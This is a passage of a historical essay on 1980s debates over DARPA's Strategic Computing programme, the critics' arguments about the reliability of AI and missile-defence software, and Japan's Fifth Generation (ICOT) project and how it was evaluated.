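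The comparison with writing is a fair answer to anyone who would reject computers because people can misuse them, but it does not address his question about purposes. A society can want literacy and still ask which books its government should pay for. Feigenbaum and McCorduck could have replied that their book promised better products and richer industries, which are purposes, but they did not address the point in their letter.

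### How a contest could favour bad promises

Together, these criticisms suggest how rivalry might lead a government to choose the wrong goals. Officials and legislators can seldom judge for themselves whether research is feasible. Brooks wrote that after a year of study he found AI much less advanced than DARPA's plan suggested. If the plan could give Brooks the wrong impression, a congressional committee had little chance of reading it correctly.

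People who cannot judge the research look for signs they can recognise, such as a self-driving vehicle or a promised date for one. A foreign rival makes these signs more important. Japan had announced a ten-year project, and an American who proposed ten years of open-ended study could seem to be accepting defeat.

Researchers then compete for the money. Suppose that several equally able groups honestly estimate how long a problem will take, and their answers range from five years to twenty. An anxious government will fund the group that says five, which is also the group most likely to have underestimated the difficulty. That gives the cautious groups a reason to shorten their estimates in the next round of funding. The Defense Science Board task force saw the pressure on researchers and thought they were "walking the difficult line between being banal and fantastical".

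Rivalry cannot be the whole explanation, because AI researchers made extravagant promises long before Japan had a plan. Weizenbaum quoted a 1958 prediction by Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind within "the visible future". Rivalry can also make a government more careful. Legislators who really fear defeat want machines that work, and a competitor's failures show what is too difficult. The argument that rivalry set the wrong goals is most persuasive when the rival is also only making promises, because each side's announcements then seem to confirm the other's.

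### An illustration: three advances and one deadline

Consider an invented application that needs three things by a fixed date: a better method of machine vision, a much faster computer, and a very large program with most of its errors removed. Each has an even chance of being ready in time, and success in one makes success in the others no more or less likely. The chance that all three arrive on time is

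½ × ½ × ½ = ⅛.

If an application depends on three independent advances, a manager could truthfully say that each has an even chance of arriving on time, yet the application would miss its deadline seven times out of eight. If each advance had an 80 per cent chance, the application would still be late almost half the time.

If the government had funded the same three projects as general research, the chance of all three being late would also have been one in eight. At least one would therefore have been ready on time in seven cases out of eight, and researchers could have used it elsewhere. The same results would usually have made the first programme look like a failure and this one look like a success.

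Real advances are not independent. A faster computer improves the odds of success by letting researchers test more ideas about vision, but the need to make the three parts work together lowers them. The figures are only an example, but they show why experts could be hopeful about the parts of Strategic Computing and still doubt its applications.

### Whether anyone would have paid for better goals

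Defenders of the applications can reply that a programme without them would have had no money, as the Pentagon official's remark to Feigenbaum and McCorduck suggests. John Alic, reviewing Roland and Shiman's history in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), also notes that the armed services had limited tolerance for research not closely linked to foreseeable uses in major weapons. On this view, McCarthy and Schwartz were comparing Strategic Computing with an ideal programme that Congress would never have funded.

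This is a strong reply to anyone who wanted no stated uses, but it is weaker against Brooks and Everett, who offered uses of their own. Their proposals, a simple assistant that pilots could try within a few years and a tank with a smaller crew, were also military applications, and they depended less on discoveries not yet made. The need to promise something does not explain why DARPA promised a vehicle that could find its own way across country.

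More modest promises might have brought in less money, however. Congress was worried about Japan and would probably have paid less for a computer that saved the Army one crewman per tank. The chip research that Brooks admired would then have received less money too.

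## The case that the systems could not be trusted with their intended uses

Brooks and Everett doubted that DARPA could build its applications in time. Another group of American computer scientists asked whether armed forces should rely on such systems even if DARPA did build them. The group began in 1981 at the Xerox research centre in Palo Alto, where a few researchers who feared nuclear war started discussing it on an internal mailing list. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes the centre as a place where people could do computing research without seeking money from DARPA. Severo Ornstein, one of the group's founders, had worked on SAGE, the air defence network, early in his career.

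Researchers and students from nearby Stanford joined the discussion. In the summer of 1982 the members chose the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR), and early in 1983 they registered it as a non-profit organisation. They copied its structure from Physicians for Social Responsibility, whose members used their standing as doctors to oppose nuclear war. By the end of the decade CPSR had 21 chapters and about 3,100 members.

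### Why CPSR argued from technical limits

CPSR's members debated whether to argue that using computers for nuclear war was wrong or that the computers would not do what the military expected of them. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the Xerox centre, often led these discussions. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist there and CPSR's first president, wanted the group to focus on the limits of computing, and its early publications mostly did.

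Arguing on technical grounds had practical advantages. Computer scientists had no special authority on the morality of nuclear weapons, but they knew better than most generals and senators how programs fail. Finn and DuPont think they gained credibility by criticising their own field, sometimes at the risk of losing research contracts. People who favoured a strong defence could also accept a technical argument.

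If CPSR had argued only that the programs of 1984 were unreliable, DARPA could have replied that it was paying for better ones. CPSR therefore needed to identify a limit that more research would not remove.

### Decisions in unforeseen situations

In 1984, Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published their case against Strategic Computing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine about nuclear dangers. They argued that AI systems, like all computer systems, "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations". They called this a "fundamental limit on their reliability", meaning that further research would not remove it. They therefore opposed using AI systems to make decisions where a mistake could be devastating.

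They made the same case in an assessment published in the Communications of the ACM in February 1985 and reprinted in the magazine Computers and People (1985). They objected to automated decisions in critical military situations, but wrote that they did not question the power of AI, DARPA's technology base or military projects as such.

Their evidence that computers misjudge unforeseen situations came from the American missile warning system. Engineers had deliberately made it oversensitive, so false alarms were routine, and a few had set off the first stages of a full alert. The rising moon caused one and a flock of geese another. A failing chip once inserted stray digits into a message reporting the number of incoming missiles, and an operator once loaded a training tape in the wrong place, so that a simulated attack looked real. Each time, people had long enough to work out, using common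 sense, that something was wrong.

No false alarm had led to a launch, which might suggest that people and machines together had been reliable enough. But DARPA expected battles to become faster, which would leave people less time to catch the machines' mistakes.

Ornstein and his two colleagues argued that the limit was permanent because nobody could write down all the knowledge that makes up common sense. When you tell a friend how to reach your house, you do not explain what to do about a fallen tree, an accident or a flat tyre. Your friend will cope by drawing on experience that neither of you could have listed beforehand. The critics concluded that the expert systems of the day had less common sense than a small child.

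The argument gives good reason to think that programmers cannot supply common sense rule by rule, but it does not show that no future machine could have it. A machine might acquire common sense in some other way, such as by learning from experience. The conclusion that the systems could not be trusted needs only the weaker claim that nobody can check before a war how a system will respond to a situation nobody has thought of, because testers would have to think of it first.

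The critics also challenged DARPA's reasoning about unpredictable battles. Its planners had written that faster battles required more computers, but that battles were also becoming less predictable, which made computers with inflexible logic less useful. They concluded that the military needed a new kind of computer that could handle the unexpected. Ornstein and his colleagues replied that DARPA was proposing to use AI in exactly the circumstances where it was most likely to fail.

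They feared that officials already trusted the technology too much, and quoted a newspaper report of a Senate hearing in April 1984. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and other officials acknowledged that lasers in space might have to fire at Soviet missiles too quickly for the White House to decide. Senator Paul Tsongas suggested running R2-D2, the robot from *Star Wars*, for president. Senator Joseph Biden then asked what would happen if the president made a mistake that provoked a real Soviet attack. "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake," Cooper said. Biden replied that Cooper had convinced him not to want Cooper running the programme.

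The hearing was about SDI, however, and the argument applies less well to Strategic Computing's three applications. The critics relied heavily on DARPA's extreme case, missile defence, which was not one of the programme's projects. If a reconnaissance vehicle drives into a ditch, the Army loses only that vehicle, and a pilot can ignore a computer assistant's bad advice. The argument is stronger for the Navy's battle management system, because officers with a few minutes to choose a strike, and no other way to assess the situation, might have little basis for rejecting its suggestions.

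Mark Stefik, an AI researcher at the same Xerox centre, defended the programme in *Strategic computing at DARPA*, published in the Communications of the ACM in July 1985. He judged it "flawed by overscheduling perhaps and problems of definition, but basically sound". Finn and DuPont report that the programme's supporters saw a chance to change computer science research for generations. These arguments defend the research, which Ornstein and his colleagues had mostly not criticised, and a person could welcome the new computers, as Stefik did, but still refuse to let them choose targets.

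### People make mistakes too

A defender of automation could also point out that people are unreliable, since it was a person who loaded the training tape. Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, added the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where the designers had given the operators plenty of scope to intervene and the operators did the wrong thing. He saw a dilemma for designers, who must either accept human mistakes or leave nobody able to correct the machine's.

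Smith thought that giving a person a few seconds to decide whether to annihilate Europe should worry us for much the same reasons as leaving the decision to a machine. He did not claim that people would do better than computers under the same conditions. He suggested using arms treaties to slow weapons down.

This is a good answer for nuclear war, where both sides would gain from having more time. It is less helpful to a ship's crew facing an incoming missile, because no treaty would give them another minute. If a computer made fewer mistakes than a tired sailor in that position, the crew would be safer with the computer. CPSR's argument therefore depends on how much damage a wrong decision could do and whether anyone could have had time to correct it.

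### What a proof of correctness proves

In the same paper, Smith considered whether the proofs used in formal methods could help if testers cannot foresee every situation. He wrote the paper for a symposium on accidental nuclear war in Budapest in the summer of 1985.

He began with a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the new warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The radar was picking up its own signals, reflected from the rising moon. The officers who met to assess the threat thought an attack unlikely because international tension was fairly low, the equipment had only just come into service, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

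Smith asked whether a proof that the warning program was correct would have prevented this. He thought not. To show how little a proof guarantees when the specification is poor, he used the example of a program that splits a number C into two factors, A and B:

1. The specification says only that A × B must equal C. A programmer writes a program and proves that it meets this specification.
2. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. This is useless but satisfies the specification, because 1 × 14 = 14.
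3. The programmer adds that neither A nor B may be 1, then rewrites the program and the proof.
4. Given 14, the new program returns −1 and −14. Their product is also 14, so the program is again "correct".

In each case the proof is sound, but the programmer still does not get the intended answer. Smith proposed calling the result "relative consistency" because it shows only that two formal descriptions agree. He thought calling it correctness was "somewhere between misleading and immoral".

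A larger gap separates both descriptions from the world. Before writing a specification, designers form a model of the problem, which has to leave things out. Smith noted that many traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal, and a bicycle contains too little to be detected, so a cyclist can wait at a red light indefinitely. The lights work as specified, but their designers had not allowed for bicycles. The designers at Thule likewise had not allowed for the moon, so a proof that the program treated strong radar echoes as specified would not have prevented the alarm.

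Smith knew of no theory that tells designers whether a model fits the world well enough. He thought they usually find out by putting a system into service and seeing what goes wrong. Simulation is no substitute, because programmers also build the simulated world from a model, which leaves out anything they have not thought of, such as the moon rising.

In a critical discussion of the paper, Ladkin calls Smith's conclusion about verification drastic. The complaint has some merit, because Smith's argument applies to all reasoning, including an engineer's calculations for a bridge, and people rightly trust bridges. The important question is how often a model is wrong in a way that matters. Smith partly addressed this by distinguishing fairly regular subjects, such as warehouse stocks and flight paths, from those that depend on human intentions, such as negotiations. War also depends on human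 intentions, and an enemy has good reason to do what the designers left out of their model.

Smith still thought proofs were useful, because trying to construct one forces programmers to state their assumptions and often uncovers mistakes. Later specialists in reliable software have largely agreed with him about the limits and uses of proofs. Jackson writes that formal descriptions of the real world are inevitably imperfect, but that verification tools can still improve reliability. Nancy Leveson, an expert on software safety whom egdaylight quotes, attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements, meaning that the programs worked as specified.

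### Parnas on missile defence software

The best-known technical criticism came from David Parnas of the University of Victoria in Canada and was aimed at SDI, not Strategic Computing. Parnas had spent more than twenty years researching software engineering, including over eight on software for military aircraft. In 1985 he joined a panel that advised the SDI office on the computing needed to manage a battle against missiles. He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985). He stressed that he did not object to weapons or military research in general.

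He first explained why software is less dependable than other engineering products. A bridge behaves continuously, so a small change in the load causes only a small change in how far it bends. If it carries 10 tonnes and 20 tonnes safely, an engineer can be confident about 15. Software lacks this continuity, so successful tests at some values may not reveal a failure at another. For example, a program that stores the number of targets in eight binary digits can count only to 255. It may pass tests with 10, 100 and 250 targets, but its count can return to zero when the 256th appears.

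Engineers can manage without continuity if a device has few possible states, because they can test them all. They can also test a computer's small circuits, since it contains thousands of copies of each. Large programs have too many states to test and little repetition. If a program's behaviour depends on 40 independent yes-or-no conditions, there are about a trillion combinations, and a machine that tested a million a second would finish in 13 days. With 60 conditions, it would need about 36,500 years. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, had already cited the lack of continuity as one reason to doubt that proofs would do for programming what they do for mathematics.

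People nevertheless use large programs every day, which Parnas attributed to trial and error. Programmers expect mistakes, correct those that testers and users find, and release the software when new ones turn up slowly enough. The military did the same, flying programmers to ships by helicopter. Parnas also mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

The designers of a missile shield could not know beforehand what the enemy's warheads and decoys would look like, or which of their own satellites and radars would survive the first minutes of an attack. They could not test the shield against a realistic nuclear attack, and the war would be over before anyone could find and correct an error. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody could be confident in advance that it would.

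He did not expect better methods to change this within twenty years. Since 1977 he had been helping the US Navy rebuild one of its aircraft programs using the best academic techniques. The project was supposed to take two to four years but was still going on in 1985. The techniques reduced errors but did not eliminate them. They worked best for people who had built something similar before, and nobody had built a missile shield.

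Parnas was harsher about expert systems. Their builders add a new rule whenever the program fails. He said this usually makes the program's behaviour hard to predict, and he trusted such programs even less than badly organised ordinary ones. He had read that the success everyone cited, a program that chose components for VAX computers, had become very hard to maintain. An expert system also needs a human expert to imitate, and he doubted that anyone could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight.

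He also rejected proofs as a solution. All the proofs he had seen were for programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks, whereas SDI's planners expected about ten million lines. Better tools might eventually handle programs of that size, but he thought a proof would be meaningless without a trustworthy specification, and nobody could write one for an attack whose main features the enemy would choose.

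### How many tests would be enough

A calculation shows how much Parnas's point about testing matters. Suppose that a system has the same chance p of failing each time it is used, and that one use does not affect the next. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. If testers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of p for which such a clean record would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

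(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

| Trials with no failures | Failure rate that testers still cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 1 in 10 |
| 300 | 1 in 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

At one trial a day, 30,000 trials would take 82 years. A single failure would raise the number required to about 47,000. If the programmers corrected the error, they would, strictly speaking, have to start again, because they would be testing a different program.

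The trials must also be realistic and independent. Running the same simulated attack 30,000 times shows only how a program responds to that attack. There were no fully realistic trials of a missile shield, so such testing could provide no evidence about its failure rate.

The calculation assumes that testers know nothing about the system except its test results. An engineer who understands a design and has seen similar designs work for years can reasonably accept fewer trials, which is how people come to trust new models of aircraft. Parnas's remark that no one had experience of a comparable system therefore matters as much as the lack of tests.

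The same figures give a much more favorable result for the Army's driverless vehicle. If the vehicle completed 300 realistic runs on varied ground without failing, the Army could be fairly sure that it would fail on fewer than one run in a hundred, which is probably good enough for reconnaissance.

### McCarthy's reply

McCarthy, who had criticised the crash programmes, did not accept this criticism of SDI. In July and August 1985 he drafted two replies to Parnas and CPSR. In the first, *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science rules out verifying even the most complex program. He argued that engineers already build software for emergencies too dangerous to stage. They could test the SDI software in simulations more demanding than a real war and use computers to check proofs of its most important parts. He regarded the figure of ten million lines as a guess, because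 nobody had yet decided what the shield would consist of.

McCarthy's best example was the program AT&T used when it changed over to electronic telephone switching. The company had never tested it from end to end, yet it worked when they turned it on. The first draft of *Statement on SDI* (1985) gives the program's length as about ten million instructions, and the second gives it as close to 50 million lines.

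Telephone exchanges show that large untested programs can work, but they have an easier job. Telephone engineers knew from long experience how people use telephones. A caller who gets a wrong number can dial again, and nobody was designing calls to defeat the exchange.

McCarthy was right that no theorem in computer science rules out reliable missile defence, and some critics did claim too much. He quoted another computer scientist, Anthony Ralston, as saying that SDI's software problems "doom it to failure" because nobody could write so many correct lines of code, but a program can contain many errors and still do its job. Parnas's best arguments support a more careful conclusion. According to Bowyer in *Video Review*, he said at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology debate that it was "absolutely impossible for us to know it would work when needed".

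How much this uncertainty matters depends on what the shield is for. McCarthy argued that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack, since Soviet planners could not be sure it would fail. His argument is reasonable if the United States keeps its own missiles and treats the shield as an extra. But Reagan had spoken of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and a country could safely give up its deterrent for a shield only if it knew the shield worked. McCarthy suspected his colleagues of exaggerating their technical knowledge to support a political cause. He had more reason to suspect CPSR, which had grown out of fear of nuclear war, than to suspect Parnas, who had worked for the military for years.

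### A decentralised shield

The panel that Parnas had left, the Eastport Study Group, reached a different conclusion in *Summer Study 1985* (1985), its report to the head of SDI. It favoured a decentralised design, which it thought engineers could make dependable. *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supported SDI, explains the reasoning. Many small computers on satellites and on the ground would each run a separate piece of software, so if one failed, the others could still direct their own weapons.

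Decentralisation can help a great deal. Suppose a missile passes three defending stations, each with a one in ten chance of failing to stop it. If the failures are independent, the missile gets past all three only once in a thousand attempts. Each station's software would also be easier to write than one enormous program, and programmers could test a single station against a real rocket.

The benefit of having three stations depends on their failures being independent. If all three run the same program, and its programmers did not foresee a new type of decoy, the decoy will fool all three. The chance of failure is then closer to one in ten than to one in a thousand. Giving each station different software would reduce this danger, but the programmers can still share a mistaken assumption about the enemy.

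In essays written before the panel reported, Parnas said he had seen designers make software survive the loss of some of its parts only when past experience showed which failures were likely, those failures were rare and independent, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought missile defence met none of these conditions. Stations also need to exchange information to avoid shooting at the same missile, and relying on one another's messages makes them less independent. The panel's decentralised design was better than a single central computer, but it did not solve the problem of knowing whether the system would work. Congress was concerned enough to ask its Office of Technology Assessment to study whether the software was feasible.

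### Misuse and military money

Arguments about misuse, unlike those about reliability, still apply if the machines work, and some critics thought a weapon that worked would be worse than one that failed. DARPA's planners had invited readers to imagine "completely autonomous" land, sea and air vehicles that could carry out attacks as well as reconnaissance. Even if such a vehicle could reliably tell a tank from a tractor, a critic concerned with misuse would still ask who would send it, against whom, and who would answer for the deaths.

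Smith's paper gives one reason to worry about a weapon that does exactly what its owner orders. Armies do not expect soldiers to obey blindly, and a soldier who murders civilians can face a court martial even if a superior ordered the killing. Soldiers' judgement is therefore a check, however weak, on their commanders, and a perfectly obedient machine would remove that check.

Jon Jacky wrote articles against AI in weapons from 1985 to 1987, covering both SDI and Strategic Computing. In his notes on those articles, *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, he recalls the tension among researchers when DARPA, once a benevolent sponsor of general research, became "militant and politicized". Many computer scientists had taken military money for years without having to think about weapons, until DARPA's three applications made the connection obvious.

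*Computing, research, and war*, by teachers at the University of California, Irvine, describes a course on military computing that they offered to undergraduates in 1987. They wanted students to know about computer science's ties with the armed forces before choosing a career, though they did not want the field to cut those ties. They complained that computer science departments hardly ever discussed the subject. One student said they had not realised how much advances in computing mattered to the military. The teachers had trouble finding money for this work, and they noted that researchers who pursued such questions found it harder to get jobs and promotion.

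Critics were also concerned about the military's share of research funding. In 1976 the civilian National Science Foundation paid for most basic research in academic computer science, but by 1985 military agencies were funding most of the field's academic research. If nearly all grants come from one source, professors who need them will tend to study what it funds, even without being told to. However, the critics could not easily show what research had gone undone as a result, and few American computer scientists would have had better laboratories without DARPA.

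Parnas, by contrast, approved of the purpose of military funding but thought the Pentagon wasted the money. He had seen the Navy spend millions of dollars on a computer design with no technical merit, and contractors produce long reports that nobody used. He blamed officials who had neither done successful research nor built real systems and so could not judge what they were buying. He also pointed out that every member of the SDI computing panel stood to profit if the programme continued.

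Several people had told Parnas privately that the shield's software was impossible but that the project should go on because it might pay for good research. Parnas asked whether this was honest when the public was paying in the hope of protection from nuclear missiles. He wrote that if the research was good, it had uses far beyond SDI, and that teams of scientists and engineers should manage it as part of an ordinary research programme. He did not explain how these teams would persuade Congress to fund the research without the promise of a shield.

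## Was Japan racing, and was it ahead?

Officials in London and Washington promoted their programmes by arguing that Japan was trying to take the lead in advanced computing and might well succeed. Japan's planners had described their aims publicly, in English, before ICOT opened. ICOT's results took ten years to arrive, but the Americans who ran Strategic Computing visited Japan and judged its chances much earlier.

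### What Japan's planners wanted

The plan came from a committee that spent two years studying which computers Japan would need in the 1990s. JIPDEC, a non-profit centre backed by the Japanese government and industry, set up the committee in 1979 under Tohru Moto-oka, a professor at the University of Tokyo. JIPDEC (1982) published a summary of the committee's findings, with the minutes of the closing discussion at the Tokyo conference of October 1981.

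The committee started from four social needs. Factories had become much more productive, but farming, fishing, distribution and public services had not, and the committee hoped computers would help them catch up. Japan could not produce enough food or energy for itself, so the committee wanted it to live by the skill of its workforce and cultivate information as "a new resource comparable to food and energy". The committee also wanted computers to save fuel and raw materials. The population was ageing quickly, which would raise medical costs while the workforce shrank, and better medical information systems and lifelong education might help. Only the second need, which made Japan depend on trade, had much to do with foreign rivals, and there the committee wrote of international cooperation as well as competition.

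The planners also cared about Japan's standing. "We no longer need chase the more developed countries," they wrote, calling for leadership and creativity in research. Okamatsu, who directed electronics policy at MITI, told the conference that the ministry had so far followed a policy of catching up, developing technologies after other countries had announced them. He called the Fifth Generation project a complete departure from this. Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who visited ICOT in its first year, reported that the project would "refute accusations that Japan is only exploiting knowledge imported from abroad". Shapiro (1992) quoted those words again when he evaluated the results.

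MITI also had commercial hopes. Carl Hewitt, an American computer scientist whose own ideas competed with logic programming, writes in *A historical perspective on developing foundations iInfo(TM) information systems* (2009) that the ministry wanted to follow its victory in memory chips by taking over the computer industry. The main obstacle was IBM, whose customers owned a great deal of software written for its machines. A company that copied those machines would always be a step behind. Logic programming, which researchers were developing mainly outside the United States, offered a way to overtake IBM without copying its machines. The JIPDEC committee had a related technical complaint, that reliance on existing software had made computer design inflexible.

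### How far this was a race

These aims were competitive, but in 1981 no other government had a comparable programme for Japan to race against. The planners were also unusually open for people trying to protect a lead. They invited foreign researchers to criticise the plan before they had finished it, and Feigenbaum gave one of the invited lectures. Moto-oka compared the project to the space shuttle, whose operators had asked the whole world to suggest experiments. ICOT's engineers reported their progress at further international conferences. *The 1988 International Conference on Fifth Generation Computer Systems* (ONRFE, 1989), an article in a US Navy science bulletin, reports that several American computer scientists attended the one in 1988. In *A Trip Report*, Hermenegildo describes how ICOT invited him from Texas that summer and placed him in the laboratory building its parallel machines.

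This openness served the planners' purpose, because a country that wants credit for original research has to let foreigners see it. But the visitors of 1981 noticed its limits. The French mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions asked whether a country that cooperated with Japan would receive all the results, and what would happen once the work came close to a product. Okamatsu made only a general promise to keep releasing information. Norbert Szyperski, who chaired the West German research organisation GMD, could not believe that Japanese companies would wait ten years before bringing anything to market.

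The committee listed "bargaining power" among the project's benefits. In an extract from their book in Creative Computing (1984), Feigenbaum and McCorduck took this to mean leverage over all kinds of industries, at home and abroad. In the Japanese summary, the phrase comes just before a sentence about the duty of an economic power to invest in new fields. The planners probably had something of both leverage and duty in mind.

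The budget suggests a less urgent effort than Americans imagined. Okamatsu told the conference that MITI had asked for about 500 million yen (about $2 million at the time) for the first year and expected to need about 10 billion yen (about $40 million) for the first three. DARPA spent more than that three-year total on Strategic Computing in 1984 alone. MITI did not have its money yet, and Okamatsu described a heated daily debate with the finance ministry, which wanted to cut spending. Companies paid some costs of their own, and the government's contribution grew later. Still, Kahn's statement that Japan planned to outspend the United States five times over on general-purpose AI must have rested on much larger figures.

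*“AI for Social Good” and the First AI Arms Race* (Garvey, 2020) traces a global arms race in AI to the 1981 announcement. That is a fair account of how other governments reacted, but Japan's project looks more like a bid for recognition and future markets, with a company, IBM, as its main opponent.

### What DARPA and Congress believed

Cooper, Kahn and others went to Japan to judge the threat. They came back convinced that the Japanese were far behind the United States in computing and AI and had chosen the wrong path, but they still used the threat as an argument. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper said later, and he recalled using the argument "unabashedly" in private conversations with members of Congress. He claimed to have gone to Japan specifically to collect material for it.

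Cooper was looking back, and saying he had exploited the alarm may have been more flattering than saying he had shared it. Kahn had written in September 1982 as if Japan might take the lead in AI, so he either changed his mind or wrote for readers who were more worried than he was. DeLauer, Cooper's superior at the Pentagon, seems to have been sincerely worried. Cooper's admission is still believable, because Kahn had wanted a large computing programme for reasons unrelated to Japan.

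The alarm in Congress was real. In April 1983 Battista, the congressional staff member, pressed Cooper, telling him that the Japanese were "invading our microelectronics industry in Silicon Valley". He added, "Look what they have done to us in the automotive industry," and said he saw every indication that computers would be next. The following year Congress passed a law that reduced the antitrust penalties companies risked by doing research together, partly so that American firms could match Japanese consortia.

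Battista was right about chips and cars, but his argument was about Japan's record in other industries, not the work at ICOT. Better information was available in the minutes that JIPDEC had published a year earlier, where Moto-oka conceded that the project lacked the resources to extend far into applications. Schorr, a research manager at IBM, called it high-risk basic research and expected some of it to fail. American computer scientists who mocked Feigenbaum as Chicken Little could have told Congress the same.

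European governments observed the project more closely than Battista and reached a similar conclusion. Treleaven, who lectured at the 1981 conference, recalls that the official delegations went home believing the project could make Japan the world leader in computer products. They had seen an impressive plan and the impressive organisation behind it, but the project had not yet produced any results.

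### A new language for parallel machines

ICOT's engineers made their most important technical decision in the first two years, when they chose a concurrent logic language instead of Prolog, which they had expected to build on. In a concurrent logic language, many small processes run at once and send each other messages. In Prolog, a machine searches for an answer by trying one rule after another and goes back when a rule leads nowhere. Logic programming was originally attractive for parallel machines because that search could be spread over many processors.

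Such a language gives up much of Prolog's automatic search. As *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains, each rule begins with a test called a guard, and the machine carries out only the first rule whose guard succeeds. Suppose a program has two rules for getting to the airport:

- If the trains are running, take the train.
- If a taxi is free, take the taxi.

A Prolog program tries the train, and if it then finds that the train will arrive too late, it goes back and tries the taxi. A concurrent logic program can check both guards at the same time, but once it has chosen the train, it cannot go back to the taxi.

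This loss has a practical benefit, because the processors no longer have to remember every alternative they passed over or undo work whose results they have already sent to one another. The language also suits programs that act on the outside world, where actions such as printing a page cannot be undone. ICOT's engineers wrote a complete operating system, PIMOS, in their version of the language, KL1. However, when a problem required a search through alternatives, programmers now had to organise it themselves, which logic programming was meant to spare them.

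Foreign researchers influenced the decision. Clark (1992), in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, says that he, his colleague Steve Gregory and Shapiro helped persuade ICOT's researchers during visits in 1983. Clark worked at Imperial College in London, so a British academic was helping to design the Japanese system in the same year that Britain announced the Alvey Programme, which was prompted by fear of that system.

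### The machines and their speed

ICOT first built single-processor machines, then a series of parallel ones called the Parallel Inference Machines. In 1993 Feigenbaum assessed the project again, this time with Howard Shrobe of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They put the measured speed at about 150 million logical inferences a second, which was within the planned range. That was 5,000 times the target for the first machine in 1983, but only 15 per cent of the billion that Gaines had given as the eventual goal.

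This was a considerable engineering success on its own terms, but inferences per second are a very poor measure of how well a machine reasons. Given the rules for a mechanic's assistant and a car with mud on its headlights, a machine that made 150 million inferences a second would wrongly conclude that the battery was flat, just as a slower machine would.

The parallel machines did best at proving mathematical theorems. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, describes how a theorem-proving program called MGTP settled problems that mathematicians had left open. One took three hours on a machine with 256 processors, and Stickel estimated that a single processor of the same power would have needed a month. A month is about 720 hours, so the work went about 240 times as fast:

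720 ÷ 3 = 240.

If 256 processors had shared the work perfectly, it would have run 256 times as fast. The month is a round figure, but the result shows that at least one kind of reasoning divides extremely well. This kind splits into many separate cases, and each processor can work through its cases without waiting for the others.

ICOT produced less in the areas that had caught the public's attention. In 1981 the committee had described computers that would understand speech and pictures, converse in everyday language, translate and learn, with intelligence approaching a human's. By the mid-1980s ICOT was concentrating on fast machines for logic programming and databases, and was doing little direct research on AI or on communication between people and computers. Feigenbaum and Shrobe found that the applications it did produce were demonstrations that nobody had put into regular use.

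*The Next Generation Computer*, from Tokyo College at the University of Tokyo, argues that Japanese researchers had a different idea of AI, one more closely tied to the needs of society and the economy, and that American visitors called the project a failure because they did not find their own goals in it. That may explain some of the visitors' disappointment, including Kahn's and Cooper's, but not why a project with social goals produced so few systems that society could use.

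### Special hardware against ordinary computers

By 1992 ICOT's machines also had to compete with ordinary computers that had improved greatly. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, believed that hardware designed for logic should have an advantage, but saw that general-purpose machines were advancing so fast that they might cancel it before a special machine was ready. For example, if a machine designed to run logic programs four times as fast as today's ordinary computers takes four years to build, and ordinary computers double in speed every two years, they will match it by the time it is finished.

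Nobody at the time had properly measured how ICOT's machines compared with standard workstations. Clark understood that ICOT intended to make the comparison, and he thought it might yet justify the special hardware. But he was doubtful, and asked about the parallel machines, "Did you really need to build five?" He expected the project's lasting legacy to be its software. Stickel pointed out that ICOT's researchers, to test their approach fully, had written everything in KL1, including some heavily used procedures that would have run faster in a lower-level language.

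Other companies and universities could not easily try the software because it ran only on ICOT's own machines. Shapiro wanted ICOT to move it to ordinary workstations and to parallel computers already on the market. Hewitt wrote more bluntly in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) that MITI's strategy "backfired" because Japanese companies refused to turn the hardware into products. The machines, meant to bypass IBM, did not run the software customers already had, and the companies whose engineers had built them did not think they could sell them.

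Hewitt credited ICOT with recognising early how important parallel computing would become. American and European researchers reached the same view in the same years, so this is evidence of ICOT's good judgement but hardly of a Japanese lead.

### How far to trust the evaluators

Most of the detailed verdicts on ICOT come from a workshop held in a Tokyo hotel on the evening of 3 June 1992. *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992), the organisers' programme, says that they expected to hear from, and wished to thank, overseas scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged" the project. They closed the meeting to outsiders so that people could speak freely. Uchida and Fuchi, who led the project, confirm in *Preface* that they asked those visitors who had worked with ICOT to present their opinions, so the project's leaders chose its evaluators.

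The evaluators were quite open about their sympathy for the project's approach. Bibel, who called the project "an outstanding success", said he had been in touch with its leaders since 1979 and shared their vision. Gallaire, in *Report on FGCS Project*, considered its scientific success indisputable and mentioned that he had directed a European laboratory with much the same approach. Shapiro joked that the "Logic Programming Mafia" had taken turns praising the project in front of two MITI officials who had to decide ICOT's future. He then proposed that ICOT fund about fifty research grants, totaling 500 million yen a year, for groups that would use its software; applicants would naturally have come from his own field.

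Alain Michard, a participant from the French national computing institute, had a more detached view. He had never dealt with ICOT directly before that week, and he explains in *Report for the Evaluation of the FGCS Project* (1992) that its research was outside his field. He therefore commented on how ICOT should distribute its results and left the science to others.

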